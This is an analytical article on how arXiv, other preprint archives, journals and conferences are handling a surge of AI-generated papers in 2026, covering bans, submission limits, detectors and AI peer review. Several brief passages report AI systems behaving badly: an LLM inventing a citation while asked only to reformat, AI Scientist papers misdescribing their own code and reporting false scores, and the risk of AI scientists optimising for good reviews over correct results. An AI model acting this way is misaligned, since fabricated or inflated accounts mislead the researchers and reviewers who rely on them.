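Sigurðsson told critics of the ban that outsiders don't see what arXiv rejects, some of which is egregious. He said the extra penalty was largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. arXiv doesn't have to punish every offender for this to work, because banning someone after a first bad paper saves moderators the work on all the ones that would have followed. The endorsement rule also helps, because a banned author who opens a new account may have to find someone to vouch for it.

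This is a good answer for repeat offenders, but it does not address Richardson's point about an ordinary researcher who rarely posts and skips the references because she is in a hurry. The ban deters her only if the risk of being caught is high enough to worry about. Sigurðsson did not tell CERN Courier how many authors arXiv had suspended, so that risk is hard to estimate.

Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, supported the ban for much the same reason as Sigurðsson. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell places on the author list. She thinks science has many rules but few ways to enforce them.

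### One invented reference

The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) describes a researcher who was rushing to meet a deadline and gave an LLM the complete and correct references for a paper, asking it only to fix the formatting. After submitting, the researcher found that the LLM had added a reference to a nonexistent paper and listed the researcher and some renowned people in the field as its authors.

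Suppose a researcher submits a paper like this to arXiv with two co-authors and 60 references, one of them fake. A moderator who reads the title and abstract will see nothing wrong. arXiv's software might detect that one reference matches no known publication, but that alone proves little, since an obscure thesis or a badly misspelt title can also fail to match. If the software misses it, arXiv will post the paper, and a reader may report it through arXiv's complaints procedure.

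Once someone questions the reference, the moderator can search for the title, look in the journal volume where it should appear, and check its supposed authors' publication lists. A wrong year or page number would suggest a real paper cited incorrectly. Here the paper doesn't exist, and the researcher has to admit that she never wrote it. The moderator records this and passes the case to the section chair.

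On appeal, she could produce her original list and the record of her exchange with the LLM. These would show that she had not meant to deceive anyone and that the research did not depend on the false reference. But they would also show that she posted an LLM's output without checking it, which is what the ban punishes. Dietterich set no minimum number of invented references, so on a literal reading one is enough. arXiv could ban all three authors for a year, including the two who never saw the LLM's version.

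Cases with a single invented reference are likely to be common. If an LLM invents one reference in 100, independently each time, the chance that a list of 60 contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The chance of exactly one false reference is 33 per cent, so almost three-quarters of the affected papers would contain only one. How arXiv treats papers with a single false reference therefore matters. The board of NeurIPS, a conference that had accepted papers with false references, was more lenient than Dietterich and said that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

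A false reference in a background paragraph doesn't make a theorem false. But a moderator with a minute per paper can't check the theorem, and a reference that the authors evidently never looked up is one of the few signs of how carefully they worked. It might be fairer to return a paper with a warning for one false reference, and reserve the ban for several or for a second offence.

### What arXiv's software can flag

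Several programs help moderators decide which papers need a closer look. Elazar and Antoniak learned from a contact at arXiv that the initial filter for reviews uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator makes the final decision on papers it flags. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv also has "pretty fancy tools" to look for plagiarism and missing references. Another program looks for papers that may contain unchecked LLM output.

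Ginsparg has also built prototypes that measure how dense the text is and how often it uses very common words such as "the" and "of". They look for passages structured like bullet points on a slide, and for traces of machine translation, which may be a sign of pasted paragraphs. A high score would only send the paper to a person for careful reading. Ginsparg does not want to reject papers automatically, since many people have good reasons to use an LLM, such as correcting their English.

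Programs like these quickly go out of date. Sigurðsson said that arXiv has many possible tools, but that testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of work. By then, the models may have changed and authors may have adapted. Morrisett wants a technical team to work on the problem because, he said, human effort "won't scale with the AI generation effort".

Even with these programs, screening creates more work for people. In July 2026 Sigurðsson said that arXiv's rejection rate had risen, and that the number of papers on hold for closer review had risen faster. A program or a moderator can put a paper on hold, and arXiv later rejects many of those papers.

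Two months earlier, Morrisett had said that the endorsement rule seemed to have reduced the number of papers arXiv rejected, and that only a handful of people had complained. Both statements could be true, since the rule may have kept out some of the worst newcomers in the spring while the growing number of submissions brought in other poor papers. Neither man gave figures, and arXiv does not publish its rejection rate.

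Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more people are sending poor papers or that arXiv has become stricter. The rule on reviews, for example, added a reason for rejection in arXiv's largest field. A fall could mean that papers have improved or that people without an endorser are giving up before they submit. To separate these effects, arXiv would have to publish the number of rejections for each reason and the number of people who started a submission but could not get an endorsement.

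### Fluent and empty papers

The ban requires incontrovertible evidence, so it will hardly ever apply to papers that merely say nothing worthwhile. Anyone can check in a minute whether a cited paper exists, and if it doesn't, there is little to dispute. But a specialist has to read a paper to judge that it says nothing worthwhile, and its authors can dispute that judgement. The Next Web points out that the ban will also mostly miss plausible but incorrect claims and made-up data.

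LLM-written papers can also pass a moderator's quick look. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and individual paragraphs can seem reasonable. Only a reader who follows the argument will notice that whole steps are missing, or that the conclusion never returns to the grand claims of the introduction.

Correct references do not show that the rest of a paper is sound. In Google's audit, the papers written by The AI Scientist had no false references, but most of them misdescribed their own code.

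The ban also encourages careless authors to fix only the visible faults. Someone whose paper has no substance can have a program look up every reference and search the text for leftover remarks. This takes little effort and makes the paper much harder to reject without making it any better. Readers still benefit, because they won't waste time looking for papers that don't exist.

The endorsement rule can stop a fluent but empty paper only if the submitter is a newcomer and the endorser reads the paper with some care, which arXiv doesn't require. The rule on reviews can also stop such a paper, because someone else must read it first, but the rule covers only a small part of one field. In October 2026, after all three rules had been announced, arXiv was still reporting a marked increase in "dense, AI-written papers". Dietterich told Gault in a statement that good papers could be held up for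 days or weeks because moderators were busy with bad ones.

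## Has the limit of two submissions a month worked?

The limit did not reduce the number of papers in its first month. arXiv received 42,152 in October 2026, 4 per cent more than in September. The limit may still have saved moderators some work, because arXiv meant it for people who send many poor papers. The public counts would not show this, because they leave out the papers that moderators reject.

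### What counts towards the two

Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. The limit applies across all fields, so a physicist who has submitted two papers in hep-th cannot submit a third in mathematics that month. Since 2024, submitters have also been limited to three active submissions at once. The answers to most of the cases below come from the questions and answers that arXiv published with the new limit, as covered by 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The answer about revisions comes from arXiv's moderation policy.

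| What happens | Does it use up one of the two? |
|---|---|
| arXiv accepts the paper | Yes |
| arXiv rejects the paper | Yes |
| The submitter deletes the paper before arXiv announces it | No |
| A co-author submits the paper | Only for that co-author |
| An author posts a new version of an existing paper | No, but after version 5 she may post only one a week |

arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead. It may also ask a particular author to submit even less than the limit allows.

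Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have to spend time on them too. But the exception for deleted papers seems to leave a loophole. A submitter who expects arXiv to reject a paper it has put on hold could delete it and send another, although a moderator may already have spent half an hour on the first.

The older rule on active submissions can also make the new limit stricter. If a paper stays active until arXiv announces or rejects it, someone with two papers still on hold from September could submit only one in October.

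### Why arXiv wanted a limit

Moderators could already restrict people who submitted too much, but they decided case by case. Boboris said that before AI there was an obvious practical limit to how fast someone could produce papers independently, and moderators stepped in when a person went far beyond it. Ten papers in a month used to be a warning sign, but now they might come from a careful researcher with good tools, and a moderator can't tell whether they do without reading them.

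Dietterich defended the limit as fair. All submitters depend on the same volunteer moderators, so a few people who send many poor papers use up time that would have gone to everyone else's. In a statement that Gault quotes, he called this "unfair to authors who continue to submit quality papers".

arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of "salami papers", which researchers make by slicing one study into several articles. The limit is well suited to the second problem. Someone who cuts a study into four now needs two months to post it all, but could post it at once as a single paper. It does less about thin papers, since anyone can still post 24 of them a year.

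### What a paper costs arXiv

arXiv spent about $24 per paper in 2025, six times the $4 that an agent may need to write one. But this is an average, and much of the money pays for staff and software that arXiv would need anyway. If it spent the same amount in 2026 and received 390,000 papers, the average would fall to about $17 even though everyone had more work to do. One more paper probably costs arXiv much less than $24, unless it causes trouble.

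arXiv received almost 9,000 support tickets in September, or about 22 for every 100 papers. If its 27 staff had shared them equally, each would have handled about 15 every weekday. In practice, moderators handle some of the tickets, but many of the staff have other jobs.

These costs exclude the time of the moderators, who are volunteers. At a minute per paper, they would need about 670 hours to look at September's submissions, which is only a few hours each for several hundred people.

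Careful reading takes much longer than a first look. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, according to the research institute Data & Society, but they now see many fluent papers that prove empty only on a closer look. If one paper in ten needed half an hour, those 4,000 or so papers would take another 2,000 hours, three times as long as the first look at everything. Preventing 100 of these submissions would save about as much time as preventing 3,000 that need only a first look.

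Authors may need far less time than that to produce such a paper. 闻乐 reports that Raphael Wimmer, who studies how people interact with computers, took 54 seconds with an AI tool called Prism to write up an experiment he had never done.

### October's record

September and October each had 22 weekdays, including one US public holiday, so extra working days do not explain the higher total that Times Higher Education reported for October.

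Year-on-year growth did not clearly slow either. October's total was 52 per cent higher than in October 2025, and submissions per weekday were 59 per cent higher. September's growth was about 55 per cent, based on Data & Society's rounded figure of 26,000 papers for September 2025.

Contaldi had seen the same thing before the month was over. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14 per cent more papers than in all of October 2025, and submissions per weekday were at or above September's rate.

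Without the limit, though, arXiv might have received even more papers in October. Growth in mathematics had been speeding up all summer. If submissions would otherwise have risen 10 per cent from September, the total would have been about 44,400, and the limit would have held back about 2,200 papers. One month's total is too little evidence to rule this out, but even with the limit, submissions did not fall back to their level of a year earlier.

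### Why most submitters never reach the limit

Contaldi predicted a small effect because most of the extra mathematics papers came from people with only one or two papers in a month. In September, 23.5 per cent of mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more that month. He treated this share as the most the limit could affect, and lowered it to 10.8 per cent after correcting for the larger number of papers in 2026.

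Even the lower figure overstates the likely reduction, because the limit still allows an author's first two papers. If each of these authors had exactly three papers and had submitted them all, the limit would have held back one in three of their papers, or about 8 per cent of mathematics papers using Contaldi's higher figure and 4 per cent using the lower one. Someone with six papers would have four held back, but only 53 mathematicians had more than five that month.

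Most of those papers would still appear later. A mathematician with three papers ready in October can post the third in November. Few mathematicians write enough papers for the limit to do more than delay some of them. It allows 16 papers over eight months, and in Nee and colleagues' data for January to August, only 289 of almost 59,000 authors in mathematics had ten or more.

Co-authors can also take turns submitting, and telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way. Four people who write everything together can submit eight papers a month. arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit.

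The true figure could be higher than Contaldi's, because he counted only accepted papers and rejected ones also use up the allowance. Someone who had two papers rejected in September and a third accepted would appear in his data as an author with one paper, but the new rule would have prevented them from posting it. His figures also cover only mathematics. Computer science, which receives about half of arXiv's papers, may have more people who submit three or more a month.

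### What the total leaves out

The limit could have helped moderators even though the number of papers posted rose. For example, people might send arXiv 44,000 papers in one month, of which moderators reject 4,000. The next month, when each person has to choose their best two, they might send 43,000, of which moderators reject 1,000. The number posted would rise from 40,000 to 42,000, but moderators would have 1,000 fewer papers to look at and far fewer bad ones to investigate.

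These numbers are invented for illustration. arXiv has not published how many papers people submitted in October (including rejected ones), how many it put on hold, or how long authors had to wait. In July, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that both rejections and holds were rising. Without figures for the months before and after 1 October, nobody outside arXiv can tell whether the limit changed either trend.

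arXiv could also test the limit more directly, since it knows who submitted each paper. It could take everyone who sent at least three papers in September and see how many they and their co-authors sent in October and November. If the co-authors' submissions rose as much as the heavy submitters' fell, the limit mostly changed whose account people used. People who sent three papers in one month tend to send fewer in the next anyway, so arXiv would need to make the same comparison for earlier months.

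### Should volunteers' time set the pace?

The most detailed criticism comes from Prachee Avasthi (2026), who supports preprints and thinks arXiv is limiting the wrong thing. (She says she "ranted to Claude", had it organise her complaints into a blog post, and then revised the draft.) In her view, arXiv has tied the amount of science that enters the public record to the time volunteers have for checking it. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight can get from one question to the next in days. Avasthi considers this work human science if the researcher chooses the questions and judges the results, and she sees no reason to hold it back.

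October's record weakens part of this argument. The limit applies to each submitter, not to arXiv as a whole, so the total can keep growing as more people submit. Before October, papers also had to wait until volunteers had time for them, and good papers could wait days or weeks behind bad ones. The limit makes the most frequent submitters wait instead. But Avasthi is right that someone who works alone and produces four sound papers a month will fall further behind every month.

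She also wants researchers to share small and unfinished results, such as a single figure with its data or an experiment that failed. arXiv asks for papers that are "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", but she thinks authors should decide for themselves whether their work is ready. Revisions don't count towards the monthly limit, so authors can still add a follow-up result to a paper they have already posted, but this doesn't work for an unrelated result.

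Avasthi proposes using machines to handle the extra papers instead. Authors would attach a trail of evidence, such as raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did. Papers with a good trail would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. Programs would also check whether an author's statistics can be reproduced from the data and whether the methods support the claims.

Some of this would help. In its audit of AI-written papers, Google found false scores by rerunning the code. But supporting evidence does not show that a paper is worth reading. The 166 papers from FARS came with code, logs and raw results, but reviewers judged most of them too weak to accept. An agent produces these files as it works, whether or not the question is interesting. In pure mathematics, there may be no data to attach.

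### Who has to wait

Avasthi points out that Dietterich blamed a small share of authors, while the limit applies to everyone. She would rather see arXiv act against those authors. With a rule for everyone, moderators don't have to decide whom to restrict or defend each decision, but the rule treats an excellent third paper the same as a worthless one.

A dishonest group can also evade the limit easily. Avasthi notes that a paper mill can rotate submitters just as a real collaboration can. The mill would need several accounts that arXiv allows to submit in the field. The endorsement rule of January 2026 makes these harder to get, but a mill that already has them can keep using them.

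People who write alone have no co-author who can submit papers for them when they reach the limit. Avasthi gives the example of a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. If the student were the sole author of five chapters and submitted each as a separate paper, the last would have to wait until the third month. The limit therefore most restricts single-author papers, the kind that grew fastest in 2026. It may also tempt some people to add a co-author who did little except provide an account.

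Another of her examples is a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. It can get around the limit more easily if a second author can submit the third paper. The limit causes more trouble where one person normally submits for the whole group. A group with six papers for the same conference now needs three submitters, each allowed to submit in the right field. If arXiv rejects a colleague's paper, the person who submitted it loses half of that month's allowance.

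Some prolific authors have also told Times Higher Education that there are explanations for their output. A long list of papers is weak evidence against an author. A senior researcher may be listed on ten papers in a month because ten students each wrote one, and if the students submit them, the limit does not affect the researcher.

### A stopgap without an end date

Boboris called the limit a "stopgap". arXiv wants time to improve its moderation tools and to work out what it should expect of authors who use advanced AI. It promised to monitor and adjust the limit but, as Avasthi complains, did not say what would have to happen before it lifted it. In mid-November, arXiv's support page still sent users to the October announcement for the submission limits.

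The limit could last a long time if arXiv waits for better tools. Its main database was not due to move to the cloud until 28 October, and the money that donors promised in September will arrive over three to five years.

A stricter limit would not necessarily reduce the number of submissions. In September 2026, 13,536 people were authors of the 8,203 mathematics papers that Contaldi examined. If each of them could submit one paper a month, arXiv could still receive 65 per cent more mathematics papers than it did. Contaldi concludes that arXiv will need more moderation capacity as submissions grow, whatever limit it sets for each person.

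## How are other archives, journals and conferences coping?

The surge extends well beyond arXiv, but unevenly. Josh Dahl runs ScholarOne, a system that journals use to receive manuscripts and manage their review. In *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), he reported that journals using it received 33 per cent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions had grown by 17 per cent in 2025. The increase was largest, at 81 per cent, for journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter, and was 20 per cent for those with more than 1,500.

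Chance probably explains part of the 81 per cent. A journal that normally gets 18 papers a quarter will sometimes get 12. It then counts as one of the smallest, and seems to grow by half when it returns to normal. The increase is also small in absolute terms, since 81 per cent of 14 papers is about 11. But many of these journals have part-time editors, volunteer boards and little office support, so even 11 more papers can be a lot of work.

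Desk rejections, in which an editor declines a paper without sending it to reviewers, had already risen by 72 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, so acceptances rose by only about 17 per cent. Papers may have got worse, or editors with too few reviewers may have become stricter.

Dahl suspects that AI has also removed a moral barrier. People who hire a paper mill have to find a seller and pay, and they know they are cheating, whereas people who ask an AI to draft a paper can tell themselves that the research is still theirs.

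SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026 it accepted 355, a pace 37 per cent above the 2025 average. It also rejects a much larger share of papers than it used to, partly because some are AI-generated, though it has not said how large. Submissions must therefore have grown by more than 20 per cent.

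Biology has been less affected. bioRxiv, its main preprint archive, posted 5,049 new papers in September 2026, according to Dementia Researcher's *AI Slop and Preprints* (2026), or about one for every eight that arXiv received. In October, openRxiv said in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) that its two archives had not yet seen a deluge like others had, although AI-assisted submissions were increasing. The difference may be because much of biology requires laboratory work. openRxiv also requires every author to belong to an organisation that it can contact about suspected fraud, which excludes some people who can post elsewhere.

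AI conferences grew earlier. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, one of the largest, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from about 15,000 for the previous one. Reviewing began in August 2025, before Denario and that winter's new agents came out, so they cannot have caused the doubling. AAAI needed more than 28,000 people to handle the papers, nearly three times as many as the year before.

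Outlets have responded in at least four ways:

| Response | Example | Main cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer kinds of paper | SocArXiv | Good papers on excluded subjects | Authors who work on them |
| Limit authors and make them explain their work | STOC 2027 | Time to record and watch videos | All authors, and the committee |
| Publish AI's papers separately | Parallel ArXiv | A second archive to run and search | Its operators and readers |
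| Have AI review papers | AAAI 2026 | Under $1 a paper, plus long reviews to read | Authors and human reviewers |

### Accepting fewer kinds of paper

SocArXiv now takes only social science, and it has suspended submissions of technical research on AI. A moderator can apply both rules after reading an abstract, without judging the paper's quality or guessing who wrote it. The rules therefore take little work to enforce and are hard to get around with a more fluent LLM.

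The rules also exclude careful technical papers on AI while leaving empty papers on sociology eligible. They have not reduced the overall workload of SocArXiv's moderators, partly because moderators now check revised papers too. In the same 30 days, moderators accepted new versions of 99 papers, more than one for every four new papers. SocArXiv watches for needless revisions because each one can put a paper back in its announcements.

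Some papers that one archive turns away move to another, a point Sang-ji Choi of Kangwon National University made in a letter to *Nature* that Dementia Researcher describes. If every archive narrowed its subjects, the least selective would receive what the others refused.

openRxiv has kept its subjects and looks for signs of neglect instead. It may decline a paper with large numbers of invented references, or one whose discussion or conclusions come entirely from an AI. This is gentler than arXiv's ban, but staff have to examine the paper and hear any appeal. openRxiv also reserves the right to limit how often particular authors submit, so it could restrict heavy users without imposing a rule on everyone.

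### Limiting authors and making them explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted new policies for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

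The public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* contained 1,665 papers in November 2026, compared with about 800 for earlier meetings. Mathematics submissions to arXiv grew by a similar proportion, 108 per cent, in September. The new rules did not prevent the increase at STOC, though more people might have submitted without them.

Under a limit of five papers per author, 333 people working alone could in principle still submit 1,665 papers. But unlike arXiv's limit, this one applies to every author, so a group cannot get round it by taking turns to submit.

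The video is more interesting because it tests whether a person understands the proof, which the text of a paper no longer shows. Someone who does can explain the main idea in a few minutes with little preparation. Someone who got the proof from an AI and never followed it has to either learn it first, as the committee wants, or read out a script that an AI wrote. The script might work, since nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake but would take far more of the committee's time.

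Watching all 1,665 recordings once would take about 278 hours if each lasted ten minutes. Reviewers could watch only the videos for papers they doubt, but every author still has to make one. The requirement is hardest on people who are uncomfortable speaking English.

### A separate archive for AI's papers

Denario's makers would rather give AI-written papers their own archive. Their Parallel ArXiv, which they described in April 2026, copies much of arXiv's design but has no moderators. An AI system publishes its finished paper on a GitHub web page with a standard layout. GitHub then alerts Parallel ArXiv, whose software copies the title, author and abstract, downloads the PDF and lists the paper. This takes 60 to 90 seconds. A daily search picks up any paper the alerts missed.

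Each paper gets a permanent identifier in arXiv's format with the prefix PX, so the first paper of April 2026 is PX:2604.00001. An LLM assigns each paper to an arXiv category. The listed author is the AI system, such as Denario, and the project's GitHub records show each step of the work.

AI programs review the papers on a companion site, Parallel Open Review. One of them, Skepthical, reviewed Claude and Denario Core Team's own description of the project. It correctly pointed out that the archive's software looks for changes only in a paper's title, author, abstract and categories, and so can miss a correction to the body. The review also recommended adding rules on spam, retractions and responsibility for errors, and evidence that the site's AI reviews are reliable.

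But when Skepthical tried to check four of the paper's statements against the works they cited, two of the checks failed for technical reasons. One failed because the cited work, the original paper on Denario, was too large to download. The review is also very long and mixes serious objections with complaints about capital letters.

The project plans to give more computing time to AI scientists whose papers get good reviews and whose results a second program can reproduce. That program did not yet exist in April. Without it, the AI scientists could learn to get good reviews rather than correct results.

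Parallel ArXiv was tiny at the start. The highest identifier that Claude and Denario Core Team mention on 9 April is 16, and arXiv received about that many papers every 17 minutes in September. Three systems were supplying papers to Parallel ArXiv, two of them versions of Denario. These figures don't cover how much people have used the archive since.

It also has competitors. ai.viXra.org has taken AI-assisted papers since March 2025, and the company that runs it also runs rxiVerse, which charges $19 a paper. clawXiv and the Journal of AI-generated Papers also accept papers by AI systems.

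The case for a separate archive is that readers know at once that a paper is by an AI, and that agents cannot send human moderators elsewhere more papers than they can check. People can also develop new standards for AI papers without changing the standards for everyone else's. And the archive becomes a dated record of what AI systems can do and where they fail.

The main weakness of a separate archive for AI-written papers is that nobody has to use it. A person who wants a longer list of publications gains nothing from a paper that names the AI agent Denario as its author, but may be able to post the same paper on arXiv under their own name. The archive therefore mostly attracts people who are already honest about how they made their papers, not the people who cause most of the problem.

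It is also hard to say which papers belong in a separate archive. Contaldi's paper on arXiv's growth, which an agent drafted under his direction, would not fit neatly into either one. Separation works for papers that no person supervised, but most AI-assisted papers fall between those and papers written entirely by people.

A good result could also go unread in an archive that most researchers ignore. Claude and Denario Core Team suggest that people could review the best papers and move them into the ordinary literature. But somebody would have to read a great many papers to find the best, which is the work a separate archive was supposed to avoid.

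Mark Hahnel, the founder of the research repository Figshare, says it is under the same pressure as arXiv. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (2026), he prefers labels to separate archives. He would let anyone post and make each contribution's status visible wherever it appears, so that readers can tell what others have checked. This would keep everything in one place, but people would still have to do the checking.

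### Reviewers who use AI

Many reviewers began using AI without waiting for a policy. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the results of running an AI detector on the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, the machine-learning conference. The detector classed 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi also ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

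Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector, and another one gives a very different answer. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the two on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference:

| Type of review | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows who wrote these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. The two detectors gave similar estimates of the share of reviews that involved any AI, 56 and 66 per cent, but different estimates of how much of the work the AI did.

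A third detector, described in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), also points to a high share of AI-generated reviews, one that rose every year from 2022 to 2025. A survey of such studies in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) gives about 20 per cent for ICLR and 12 per cent for the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025. But that detector was trained on only 160 human and 160 AI reviews of ICLR papers, and its perfect score on those same reviews is little evidence of how well it does on new ones.

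ICLR lets reviewers use AI to correct their English, but having it write the whole review may break the conference's code of ethics. Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and took this as a sign that reviewers were also leaving the judgement to AI. That is plausible, but reviewers in a hurry may be both more generous and more likely to use AI.

Conferences have struggled to control reviewers' use of LLMs. In response to complaints, ICLR pointed to its rules that reviewers must disclose any LLM use and take responsibility for the output. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let authors choose in 2026 whether their reviewers could use LLMs. It watermarked the PDFs to catch reviewers who used LLMs after agreeing not to, and flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews. As a result, it rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of its submissions, according to *Stop Automating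 Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

### How well do AI reviewers find errors?

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no score and did not replace any human reviewers. It examined each paper in five stages, running code to check the mathematics and searching the web for related work, then criticised and revised its draft review. Together, the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing.

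To measure how well the system finds errors, Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant flaws in papers from the previous year's meeting, one at a time. They then had a second LLM judge whether each review identified the flaw. The full system caught 64 per cent of 783 flaws, and a single simple prompt caught 43 per cent. The results varied by type:

| Type of flaw | Simple prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
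| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Story (the paper's overall argument) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system did worst on significance, where archives most need help because so many of the new papers are sound but trivial. The test did not give human reviewers the same altered papers, so it does not show whether the system beats them. It also did not count false alarms, so it does not penalize a reviewer that catches many planted flaws by listing every conceivable complaint, which would waste a lot of the authors' time.

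In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. But they also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor points and contain mistakes. About half of the committee members who answered said the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of a paper. People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

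Baumann and colleagues argue that AI should not write reviews yet, partly because AI reviewers repeat themselves. When they had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22 per cent of them. The most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1 per cent of papers. Having several reviewers is useful because they notice different things, and much of that benefit disappears if they all ask the same questions.

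They also found that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. When they gave an LLM a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper without new experiments, scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Authors can do this openly because conferences allow AI help with writing.

Human scores predicted which papers ICLR would accept better than scores from reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for scores from the AI-generated reviews. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have ignored those that sounded AI-generated.

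The evidence supports using AI to look for mistakes but not to decide what deserves acceptance. One way to do this is to offer the check before submission, as STOC did for its 2026 meeting. Authors could ask for automated feedback on a paper, and the organisers promised not to keep the paper or train a model on it. An author can easily ignore a bad comment, and reviewers never have to read it.

### How rejected papers can help others get in

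Extra submissions can affect a conference's decisions even if the conference rejects them all. In *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could exploit this at conferences that accept about the same percentage of papers each year.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 ordinary papers and accepts 25 per cent, or 2,500. Then someone sends another 2,000 that an AI has generated, all of them worthless. If the conference still accepts 25 per cent, it now has to accept 3,000 papers. All of these come from the ordinary 10,000, whose acceptance rate rises to 30 per cent. In general,

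r′ = r · (1 + A / H)

where r is the conference's fixed acceptance rate, H the number of ordinary papers, A the number of AI-generated ones, and r′ the rate for ordinary papers. The 500 extra papers that get in are ones the conference would otherwise have rejected.

Deliberately submitting fake papers to get real ones accepted is inefficient, because everyone else's papers benefit too. In the example, a person with ten ordinary papers who submitted 2,000 fake ones would get an average of half a paper more accepted. The scheme would be worthwhile only for someone with many papers just below the old cut-off, such as a paper mill. Shan and colleagues present it as a potential threat, not something that has happened.

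A fixed acceptance rate also lowers the standard if thousands of people each send one weak AI-written paper in good faith. The effect at ICLR was probably small. Emi found that 9 per cent of the papers there were more than half AI text. With a fixed acceptance rate of 30 per cent, ICLR would have accepted 33 per cent of the other papers even if it had rejected all of these.

Some conferences seem to keep their acceptance rates steady. NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5 per cent of papers from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. AAAI's rate varied much more, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. A steady rate doesn't prove that organisers aim for one, since the share of good papers may stay much the same as a field grows.

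A conference can remove the problem by deciding in advance roughly how many papers to accept, however many are submitted, but it would then have to turn away good work in an unusually strong year. It could also charge for submissions, as the AI conference IJCAI did in 2026. A fee makes it expensive to submit 2,000 fake papers, but Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, has warned that fees favour well-funded groups.
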